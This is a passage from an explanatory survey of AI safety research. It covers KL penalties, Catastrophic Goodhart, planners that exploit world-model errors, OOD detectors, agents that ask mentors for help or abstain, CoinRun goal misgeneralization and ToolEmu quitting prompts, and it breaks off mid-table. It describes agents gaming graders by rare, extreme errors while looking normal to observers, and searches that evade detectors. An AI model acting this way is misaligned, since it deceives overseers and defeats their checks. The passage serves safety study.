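The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, and the agent asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. The agent's divergence from the humans is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so any limit on the second also limits the first.

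This repairs the proof, but the pessimistic imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and nobody has a practical approximation with the same guarantee. The researchers suggest training several models and comparing them. If a catastrophe is possible, however, they are reluctant to endorse this approach without a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses.

### Very large errors at a very small divergence

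KL penalties can fail even with a perfect base distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the grader's errors have a heavy tail, an agent can get an arbitrarily high average grade at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true value. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

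An agent can raise its average grade by making an enormous error slightly more common. Suppose it raises the probability of an error above *t* to 10/*t* and otherwise follows the base distribution. This adds at least about 10 to the average grade. The table shows how far this moves the agent from the base distribution if the base probability of such an error is 1/*t*³ (a heavy tail) or *e*^(−*t*) (a light tail).

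| Size of error, *t* | How often the agent causes it | Divergence with the heavy tail | Divergence with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent does best by cheating rarely but in extreme ways, so anyone watching it would see normal behavior nearly all the time. This strategy is not worthwhile with the light tail, because larger errors are too improbable.

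The paper also proves that gradually relaxing the penalty can make the average true value arbitrarily high if true value has no upper limit and the errors have a light tail and are independent of true value. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the grader is accurate on very good and very bad plans and makes errors only on mediocre ones. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality, mediocre plans will get the highest grades if the errors are large enough.

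Heavy tails limit quantilizers too. The 1/*q* bound still applies to the average size of the error, so a quantilizer with a fixed *q* can't get an unlimited grade in this way. But selecting ever higher grades means shrinking *q*. Kwa and colleagues prove that as this happens, the average true value falls back to that of the base distribution if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. A very selective quantilizer would then take on more risk than an imitator without achieving a higher average true value.

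To check whether real graders have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that grade text according to human preferences. They graded 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to grade 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though Starling's grades for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling would grade highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats, and its average grade would rise by less than 0.03.

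These results are reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 30,000 would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million texts, and the paper says a stronger search might find one. It also reports that reward models with apparently light tails still give poor results under heavy optimization, and suggests that the errors may not be independent of true value.

Designers can remove the heavy tail by capping the grade, so that no plan gets more than, say, 10 points. This works if very high grades are always mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses have heavy tails. If its reward were capped, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

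## Experiments with planners that check their own plans

Simulated robots let researchers test whether a search really ends up at plans that its model gets wrong, and whether a familiarity check helps. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, use a common design for such planners. A fixed image network turns each camera picture into a list of numbers called a latent state. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. By applying it repeatedly to a sequence of actions, the planner gets a predicted final state *ẑ*, and it looks for the sequence with the lowest

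cost = ‖*ẑ* − *z*_goal‖²,

where *z*_goal is the latent state of a picture of the goal. The grader here is just a formula, so its mistakes come from the world model and the image network.

Two common methods search for an action sequence with a low cost. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest cost, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. Gradient-based planning starts from one random sequence, calculates how a small change to each action would change the cost, adjusts all the actions to lower it, and repeats. It is much faster than CEM because it needs far fewer predictions. With either method, the robot can carry out the first few actions and then plan again from wherever it has ended up, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

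### Why the search finds bad predictions

The world model learns from recordings of experts, but the cost doesn't penalize plans that differ from what experts do. Suppose the robot has to push a block to a mark. The best plan similar to the experts' leaves the block 2 centimeters short, as the model correctly predicts. In another plan the arm only grazes the block, but the model wrongly predicts that the block slides to the mark. The second plan has the lower cost, so the planner picks it and the block stays where it was.

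Errors also compound, because each prediction is the input to the next. If an error grows by 30 percent at every step, a tenth of a millimeter becomes 19 millimeters after 20 steps. A long plan can therefore go badly wrong even if the model is nearly right about each action.

To measure the effect, Parthasarathy and colleagues ran plans in a simulator and compared the model's prediction at each step with what happened. On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the model's error was larger for the planner's action sequences than for the experts'. Success also depended heavily on the type of search. When the planner carried out a single plan without replanning, CEM succeeded in 78 percent of PushT trials and the better of two gradient methods in 54 percent. In a maze task, the figures were 90 and 24 percent.

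Exploited errors explain only part of this gap. A gradient search can also get stuck at a mediocre plan when every small change makes the predicted outcome worse. The researchers suspected both causes from the start.

### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

One remedy is to train the model on the plans that the search finds. In the version that Parthasarathy and colleagues tested, the planner finds its own actions to get from the start of an expert recording to its end. The simulator then runs those actions and records the states that actually result. The researchers add this corrected trajectory to the training data, train the model further and repeat the process.

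Their other remedy doesn't need a simulator. For each recorded step, they look for the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error, then train the model to predict the original outcome despite the change. This adversarial training makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly as the actions change, so a gradient search is less likely to get stuck.

The table shows success rates in percent when the robot replans as it goes. The first three rows use the better gradient method.

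| World model and search | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Retrained on the planner's trajectories | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Adversarial training | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| Original model with CEM | 92 | 90 | 82 |

With replanning, retraining on the planner's trajectories helped in the maze and made no difference on the other two tasks. Without replanning, it lowered success from 54 to 52 percent on PushT and from 24 to 14 percent in the maze, but raised it from 10 to 18 percent on Wall. Adversarial training helped on all three tasks, with and without replanning.

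The PushT result is the most relevant to a familiarity check. After retraining, the model was at least as accurate on the planner's trajectories as on the experts', so by that measure the planner's plans had become familiar. They still failed as often as before. A detector that measured the model's accuracy perfectly would have approved many more of these plans without raising the success rate.

Retraining also requires carrying out the bad plans. This is harmless in a simulator that already has the right physics. A household robot would have to break vases to collect the same data, and it would still have no data about the next unfamiliar object. Adversarial training avoids the breakage, but it makes only small changes to recorded states, so it would not add a vase to a counter that never had one.

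### Penalizing unfamiliar plans during the search

Designers can steer the search away from plans that the model is likely to get wrong, instead of improving the model. An early example is Text2Motion, a 2023 planner in which a language model proposes sequences of robot skills such as picking up or pushing an object. In the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which has a chapter on Text2Motion, Agia (2026) treats this kind of planning as a search for the sequence most likely to succeed. A sequence's estimated chance of success is roughly the product of the estimates for its skills.

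One overrated skill can then decide the ranking. Three familiar skills with a 0.9 chance of success each give a product of 0.73. Replacing one of them with an unfamiliar skill mistakenly rated 0.99 raises the product to 0.80, so the planner picks the worse plan. Text2Motion's check measures disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Five networks might rate the familiar skill between 0.88 and 0.92 but give the unfamiliar one 0.99, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.3. The check fails if all the networks make the same mistake, as with the robot whose networks had all learned to rate only the coffee. Agia's chapter tests four hypotheses, none of them about the detector, so its main results are evidence about the planner as a whole.

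Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, tested a novelty penalty more directly. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the same latent states as the world model. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, at least in theory, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. The planner uses CEM and gives each candidate the cost

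*L* = *L*_goal + *w* · Σ *L*_novelty,

where the sum runs over all the predicted states and *w* sets how much novelty matters. The penalty therefore influences which candidates survive each round of the search.

They ran the planner on three simulated tasks: pushing a pile of small particles, pushing a rope, and moving a cloth. They kept the training sets small, with as few as 100 recordings of random actions, so that the world model would have gaps. The table shows the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal over five scenes per task.

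| Weight on novelty, *w* | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −8 | 27 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 18 | 42 |
| 0.375 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 34 |

The headline comparison uses the best weight for each task and gives improvements of 7, 27 and 42 percent. These are probably too high, because picking the best of four noisy results on the same five scenes is a small case of the optimizer's curse. Averaged over all four weights, the improvements are about 2, 17 and 27 percent. The planner with checking beat the unchecked planner on rope and cloth at every weight, so the benefit there seems real, though five scenes is a small sample. The particle result is hard to tell from noise.

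The design has two weaknesses that matter more when the search is stronger. First, it adds two terms together, so a good enough predicted outcome can make up for unfamiliar states. Second, the autoencoder receives only predicted states, so it would probably not flag the simulated car that jumps out of the purple rectangle. Jing and Boularias also note that their penalty biases the planner against unseen states, including useful ones.

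### Asking whether an action could have had its predicted effect

A check on the transition itself might catch the jumping car. *PLUME* (Kumar, Iba and colleagues, 2026) built such a check into a planner for a robot hand that turns screwdrivers and valves. Its world model also estimates hidden properties, such as friction and the object's shape, and updates these estimates as the hand moves.

The planner samples a batch of plans from the world model, scores them, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. Kumar and his co-authors found that scoring by predicted reward alone can favor plans that exploit the model's errors. They therefore multiply the reward at each step by a factor that depends on likelihood:

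score = Σ γ*ᵗ* · *rₜ* · exp(ℓ*ₜ*/λ).

Here *rₜ* is the predicted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ is a discount on later steps, and λ sets how strict the check is. The log-likelihood ℓ*ₜ* measures how plausible the action is given the states before and after it. If the model predicts that a car leaps sideways while the wheel points straight ahead, the action doesn't fit the change and ℓ*ₜ* is very low. This version worked best in their tests, but it is still a density, so its value depends on the units used.

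Multiplying is stricter than adding a penalty, because a high reward at a step can't offset a factor near zero. But the score then adds up the steps, so high rewards at later steps can still outweigh an impossible one. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the discount is negligible. A feasible plan scores 0.5 at each step, for a total of 10. Another plan scores 0.5 at the first step, 0 at the second, where it makes an impossible jump to the goal, and 1 at each of the remaining 18. Its total is 18.5, so the planner prefers it.

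In a second check, the planner adds up the log-likelihoods over each generated trajectory, so one impossible step counts heavily. The hand stops if the average total across trajectories falls below a threshold. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by running trials without the check and finding the value that would have worked best, so the threshold is suited to the failures that occurred in those trials.

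In 150 simulated screwdriver trials, the PLUME hand avoided dropping or dislodging the screwdriver 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the best competing method. The PLUME hand also ended closer to the target angle, 0.88 radians away compared with 1.27, so it apparently didn't avoid drops just by stopping early. On a real robot, PLUME succeeded in 28 of 30 trials and the competing method in 26 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

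These comparisons provide little evidence about the likelihood check by itself. The competing methods neither estimate friction or shape explicitly nor choose among sampled plans in this way, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

### Two scores from a diffusion planner

A planner that generates trajectories with a diffusion model may be able to use the same model to detect unfamiliar ones. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from its training examples. To test a new trajectory, the planner can add noise to it, have the model remove the noise, and measure how far the result is from the original. This test works only if the model restores trajectories more accurately when they resemble its training examples.

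*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains how this can fail. Suppose half the training examples lie at −1 and half at +1, and an unfamiliar input lies at 0. Under heavy noise the model can't distinguish the two groups, so it predicts their average, 0. The squared error is then about 1 for the familiar inputs and about 0 for the unfamiliar one, but the detector needs the unfamiliar input to have the larger error.

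Their second score measures sensitivity. They nudge the noisy input slightly in 32 random directions and record how one of the network's middle layers responds. In the example, a nudge at 0 changes the guess about which group the input belongs to, so the response there is strong. The sensitivity score adds up the strengths of the three strongest patterns of response. The detector scales both scores to have the same mean and spread on familiar data, then takes their weighted average.

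Developers need to choose the layer and the weights without any unfamiliar examples. Javid and colleagues create substitutes for unfamiliar trajectories by adding noise to the states or actions of familiar ones, shuffling their time steps, or reversing time. They then choose the layer that responds best to these distortions.

They tested the detector on recorded movements of three simulated walking and hopping robots. Each model learned from one set of recordings and had to distinguish it from the others. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained controller, and the "medium-replay" recordings come from all of its training up to that point. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison.

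| Robot and training set | Random movements | The other medium set | Expert movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.999 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.997 | 0.513 | 0.999 |
| Hopper, medium | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1.000 | 0.579 | 0.998 |
| Walker2d, medium | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.993 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 1.000 | 0.516 | 0.882 |

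Random movements are easy to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.997 for every model. Medium movements are nearly impossible to distinguish from medium-replay data, with AUROCs from 0.513 to 0.579. But the medium movements resemble part of the replay data, so a detector that classifies them as in-distribution could be right, and the experimenters could be wrong to label them out-of-distribution.

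The expert column is more worrying if the detector is used as a safeguard. A planner should be looking for an expert's movements, but the detector flags most of them almost as reliably as it flags random ones. A robot that learned from mediocre recordings and refused unfamiliar plans would not improve beyond that level.

### Testing a detector against a search

The checks differ in whether they influence which plan the search picks.

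| Detector | Role in choosing the plan | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Jing and Boularias) | Adds a cost to every candidate in every round | Distance from the goal |
| Step likelihood (Kumar and colleagues) | Helps rank the sampled plans | Success at the task |
| Likelihood threshold (Kumar and colleagues) | None; it stops the robot | Success at the task |
| Reconstruction and sensitivity (Javid and colleagues) | None; it scores recordings | AUROC |

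Only one study in the table reports a detection rate, and it doesn't use search. The two studies that use search report task performance instead. None of these results show how many of the bad plans found by a search get past the detector, as a share of the total, which is what a designer would most like to know. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 on random movements might do much worse on such plans, because a search that includes the detector's score in its objective favors plans the detector scores as familiar.

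The researchers also chose the unfamiliar cases, and that choice can affect the results more than the method does. When Javid and colleagues tested their detector on photographs, its AUROC ranged from 1.000 to 0.544 depending on which collections they paired. The lowest was for a model trained on small photographs of a hundred kinds of objects, with celebrity faces as the OOD images. It rose to 0.769 when they used a separate set of faces to choose the layer and noise levels. Knowing what kind of novelty to expect helps a lot, but developers of a planning agent usually won't know.

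Jing and Boularias tested their penalty with a planner that searches over plans, so their result is some of the better evidence that a detector can help. But the search method, CEM, is a fairly weak test, because it only compares candidate plans and never calculates how to change a plan to lower its novelty score. A gradient-based planner could do that, since an autoencoder is a neural network with gradients, and the penalty might then work much less well.

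A more direct experiment would be easy to run in simulation. Researchers could let the planner choose among 100, 10,000 and a million candidate plans with the detector switched on, run the chosen plans in the simulator, and measure how often the detector had passed a plan whose predicted outcome was badly wrong. If that rate stayed flat as the number of candidates grew, the worry about repeated selection would look exaggerated for planners of this kind.

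### A goal that was missing from the training data

A world model can pass every ordinary test and still be useless for planning. An appendix to *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in FourRooms, a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent learned its world model from 200,000 recorded moves.

Each recorded episode ended as soon as the agent touched the goal. As a result, none of the 200,000 moves started from the goal square, and the network that turns observations into latent states never learned to represent an agent standing there. When the researchers decoded the agent's position from its latent state, the result was off by 10.5 squares for the goal square and by about 0.005 squares elsewhere.

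The planner looks for actions whose predicted final state matches the latent state of the goal. That latent state was badly wrong, so no predicted plan could end at the goal, and the success rate was 0.00. In the usual tests, the model perfectly predicted single moves and long sequences and perfectly encoded the agent's position. These tests did not reveal the problem, and a million more test moves would not have revealed it either, because all the test moves came from the same kind of episode as the training data.

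The researchers then made one change, letting the agent that collected the data walk through the goal square instead of stopping there. The success rate rose to 1.00 for both versions of the model in every repetition, while the ordinary test results stayed the same. In this case the planner had the right goal from the start, unlike in goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

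The appendix doesn't report a test of an OOD detector. A good detector would presumably have flagged the goal square, and the developers could have seen what was missing from the data. But using the detector to block flagged plans would have left the success rate at 0.00, because every correct plan ends on that square.

The paper's main experiments concern a failure that a familiarity check would probably miss. Li and colleagues added squares to the FourRooms display that change at every step regardless of what the agent does. With 30 or more of these squares, the world model's predictions for different actions became almost identical, and the average distance between them fell from about 1.28 to 0.002. The model's overall prediction score still kept improving, because most of what it had to predict was now the squares.

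The share of goals reached fell to 0.57 with the standard model, but was still 0.92 to 0.93 with a version that separates the effect of each action from the average over all actions. The moving squares were in the training data, so every state was familiar and a detector would have had nothing unfamiliar to flag.

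## Proofs and tests of agents that ask for help or stop

A detector that only blocks unfamiliar plans would have permanently kept the FourRooms agent away from its goal. If the agent could ask someone instead, it might learn that the goal square is safe and go there. Plaut's research agenda, the source of the coffee robot example, centers on agents that recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, ask a supervisor for help, and do something harmless until help arrives.

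Trial and error is a bad way to learn when a mistake can be permanent. Plaut illustrates this with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so an agent that can learn only by acting has to guess. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

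### A mentor and a distance check

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption and give the agent a mentor. At each of *T* steps, the agent observes a situation *x*, described by *n* numbers, and either acts or asks. When it asks, the mentor chooses the action and the agent observes the choice. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe can be any irreparable harm, such as a fatal mistake in surgery. The chance of avoiding one altogether is the product

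μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs, because taking a risk without harm doesn't reveal how large the risk was.

Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to shrink to zero, whereas learning theorists are usually satisfied if the average loss per step does. The stricter standard is needed because a small average risk can still add up to near-certain catastrophe. If an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, its average risk is only 1 in 100,000 per step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is about 1 in 23,000.

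They also assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Write *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action in situation *x*. For any other situation *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the situations and *L* is a constant. If *L* is 0.01 per centimeter, copying what the mentor did in a situation 3 centimeters away costs at most 3 percentage points of safety.

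Even with this assumption, an agent that asks rarely can fail badly. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and nothing about one section reveals which action is safe in another. The wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong there about half the time. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have run no risk. Plaut and colleagues let the number of sections grow with the number of steps and prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

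Their positive result limits how complicated the mentor can be. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of richness from the theorems on detection. No situation may be vastly more likely than it would be if situations were spread evenly. (A stricter condition on the class, finite Littlestone dimension, allows situations to arrive in any order.)

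The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and follows one chosen at random according to the weights, a standard method called Hedge. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. Before acting, it searches its earlier questions for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks. Because the check covers the action as well as the situation, the agent will ask before reaching across a familiar counter in a way the mentor never has.

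Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Together they make the regret shrink roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), ignoring logarithms, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)). In the long run, the agent is almost as safe as its mentor and almost never needs to ask, but the table shows that getting there can take a very long time.

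| Numbers describing a situation, *n* | Increase in *T* that halves the bound on regret | Increase in *T* that halves the bound on the asking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| 5 | about 2,000 times | about 4 million times |
| 10 | about 2 million times | about 4 trillion times |

These are upper bounds, so a real agent might become self-sufficient much sooner. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that closely matches a reckless mentor will also be reckless.

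In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut and three co-authors extend the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and that must also earn a high reward. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its state is close to the state in a relevant earlier question, and asks for help otherwise. The guarantee is weaker because only the average regret per step falls to zero.

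Local generalization assumes that the agent already has the similarity measure a detector would have to find. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know which features make two situations similar, as long as it can compute the distances, and that an OOD detector's score could replace the distance. But computing those distances is a substantial requirement. If the *n* numbers leave out vases, local generalization is false and the guarantee no longer applies. Plaut concedes that the algorithm needs perfect distances, which he calls unrealistic.

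Dropping the assumption altogether doesn't work either. If every departure from the mentor's choice were a catastrophe, the agent would have to match the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this in general without asking for help too often, even when the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension.

### Pessimism in place of distance

An agent also doesn't need a distance measure if it considers many hypotheses about the world and prepares for the bad ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) coins the word "saferous" for behavior that is "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is a condition that held throughout training. Even an ideal learner stays uncertain whether it was trained to be safe or saferous, much as the ideal imitator could not rule out smashing the vase.

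Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that acts on this uncertainty. It starts with a countable set of world-models and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. From all possible policies, it chooses the one with the best worst case:

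max over policies π of (min over kept models ν of the value of π in ν).

Suppose the coffee robot assigns 90 percent probability to a model in which broken vases don't matter and 6 percent to one in which all reward stops when a vase breaks. The direct route has a value of 0.9 in the first model and 0 in the second, while the detour has a value of 0.8 in both. With β = 0.95, the robot keeps both models, so the direct route has a worst case of 0 and the robot takes the detour. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first model, so it takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

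Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what is possible. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate what the mentor would achieve. The mentor chooses the action if this result is better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero.

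Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking goes to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause that event. The designers don't have to know how to describe the event. The mentor doesn't have to recognize a dangerous plan either, which is useful because people may fail to spot a harmful sequence of actions they would never take themselves.

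The protection covers only unprecedented events. Once the mentor has broken a vase by accident, the theorem no longer protects against the agent breaking one. The protection also covers harmful and useful events alike, so enough pessimism to prevent the first broken vase could also prevent the first solar cell of a new kind, unless the mentor makes one first. Other conservative designs share this drawback, but here it is part of the theorem.

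Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. This assumption is mild if the set includes every computable world-model, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. With a smaller set, the agent may have no hypothesis in which vases matter. So the prior determines which unfamiliar actions seem risky, much as the distance measure does in the mentor theorem. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because of the computing problem, though they think it is too early to abandon them.

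### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may not be available, so Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that must act without one. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step, it either commits to that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

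The origin represents a fully familiar situation, and distance from it measures how far out of distribution a situation is. The expected reward from committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The expected loss from committing at distance *d* is therefore less than *L* · *d*. If the agent knows *L* and *d*, it can calculate this limit before committing.

Two theorems show why the agent needs caution and when caution can't help. In the first, very distant situations are rare, but not rare enough to keep the average distance finite. An agent that always commits at the first step without checking the distance can then have an infinite expected loss.

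The other theorem says that when every situation is far away, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, all at distance 1,000, and *L* is 1. As far as the agent knows, committing could either earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. If it never commits, it may miss a total reward of 1,000, but if it commits even once to find out, it may lose 999.

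Between these extremes, the agent can explore carefully. It divides the space into small bins and draws a boundary around the origin. Inside the boundary, it commits in each bin until it has good evidence that committing does harm there. Outside, it always abstains. The agent sets the boundary farther out when it has more steps ahead of it, because it can tolerate a larger total loss. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step falls to zero, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

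The agent may abstain forever in situations far from those it has seen, even where its policy would have worked well. It also makes real mistakes in situations where it does act. The harm is limited, which would be acceptable if the agent might spill coffee but not if it might injure a patient.

| Agent | Where help comes from | How it judges new situations | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
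| Mentor and distance check | A mentor | Distance to earlier questions, plus a known class of mentor policies | Total risk approaches the mentor's, and questions become rare |
| Pessimistic agent | A mentor | A prior that includes the true world | Value reaches at least the mentor's, and unprecedented events are unlikely |
| Abstaining learner | A harmless fallback action | Distance from a familiar point, plus rewards that change gradually | Average regret per step falls to zero |

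### The coin and the right wall

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and gaps. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the wall, still jumping gaps and dodging enemies competently. This is goal misgeneralization, because going to the wall matched the intended goal only during training. As with the vase, the training data fit both goals, here reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

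More varied training helps agents generalize. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it, even though its training never placed one near the left end. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar coin position would therefore raise an alarm for this agent as well as for one trained on less varied positions, though only the second needs help.

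Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could recognize the problem by itself. They trained one agent on the original levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. At each step of a test level, the first agent either chose its own action or let the mentor choose. They ran every method on 1,000 levels and compared the average reward at equal rates of asking for help.

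Five of the methods used the agent's confidence in its action. For example, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability was low or when its probabilities were spread widely over the actions. Two other methods used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the center. One applied it to the raw game image and the other to the agent's internal representation of that image.

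Every method did better than never asking for help. But asking at random moments clearly beat all five confidence methods and did about as well as Deep SVDD, so using Deep SVDD to choose when to ask added nothing over random timing.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's confidence in the training levels, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would make it ask on 20 percent of training steps. On the test levels, where the coin had moved, it also asked on very nearly 20 percent of steps, so its overall confidence apparently hardly changed.

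With the confidence methods, the agent also asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. A planning agent with the same problem would ask about the vase only after it broke.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels to choose at each step between the agent's action and the mentor's. Both did far better than any detector, and better than the mentor alone. The policy that received the game image asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent. It asked mostly near ledges, where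 many of the coins were.

The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin at all. This is plausible, since training had never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall, but the evidence is indirect. Asking for help near ledges may have worked well enough that the policy never learned to use faint information about the coin. The raw-image version of Deep SVDD had access to every pixel and still did poorly, perhaps because a coin takes up so few of them.

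### A timer that beat the detectors

Plaut describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, still under submission in early 2026, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked. The baseline asks at random at the start of a level. Deep SVDD again failed to beat random asking, and so did an ensemble of networks. The two best methods were a threshold on the highest action probability and a rule that asks with a small fixed probability at every step.

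The fixed-probability rule works roughly like a timer. If the agent asks with a probability of 0.2 percent per step, there is an 18 percent chance that it has asked after 100 steps and a 63 percent chance after 500. A level that goes normally ends early, while an agent standing at the wall without a coin keeps getting more chances to ask. Plaut compares the rule to a worker who notices that a job is taking unusually long and decides to get help.

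The new arrangement may also explain why the confidence threshold did better here than in the 2024 tests. When help lasted only one step, asking for it at the right-hand wall was nearly useless, because the agent took over again and stayed there. A mentor who keeps control can walk back to the coin, so a late request is enough. If this explanation is right, the improvement came from an easier test rather than earlier detection.

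Plaut acknowledges that the timer works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. A timer should do much worse there, since the agent would often die before asking for help. Even in the existing game, all the methods had at best moderate success. The plotted average rewards run from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the unaided agent already gets the coin on most levels, presumably because it often runs into the coin on the way to the wall.

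### Telling language models that they may quit

There is no obvious way to train a mentor for language-model agents, which use tools such as email and banking software. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) therefore tested quitting instead in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios with 36 toolkits and nine types of risk. A language model simulates the tools, so no real money or medical records are involved, and it steers the simulation towards situations where the agent is likely to fail. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important. For example, an agent told to give Alice Smith access for a delivery may let in the wrong person.

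The researchers ran 12 models with three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting, and a simple quit prompt told the agent that it could stop at any time. The detailed prompt required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information to act safely, or didn't know enough to judge the risks. A colleague who knew nothing of ToolEmu wrote the detailed instructions, so they are less likely to be tailored to the test. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, graded every run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3.

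The detailed prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". The table compares the baseline with the detailed prompt for half the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Scenarios in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
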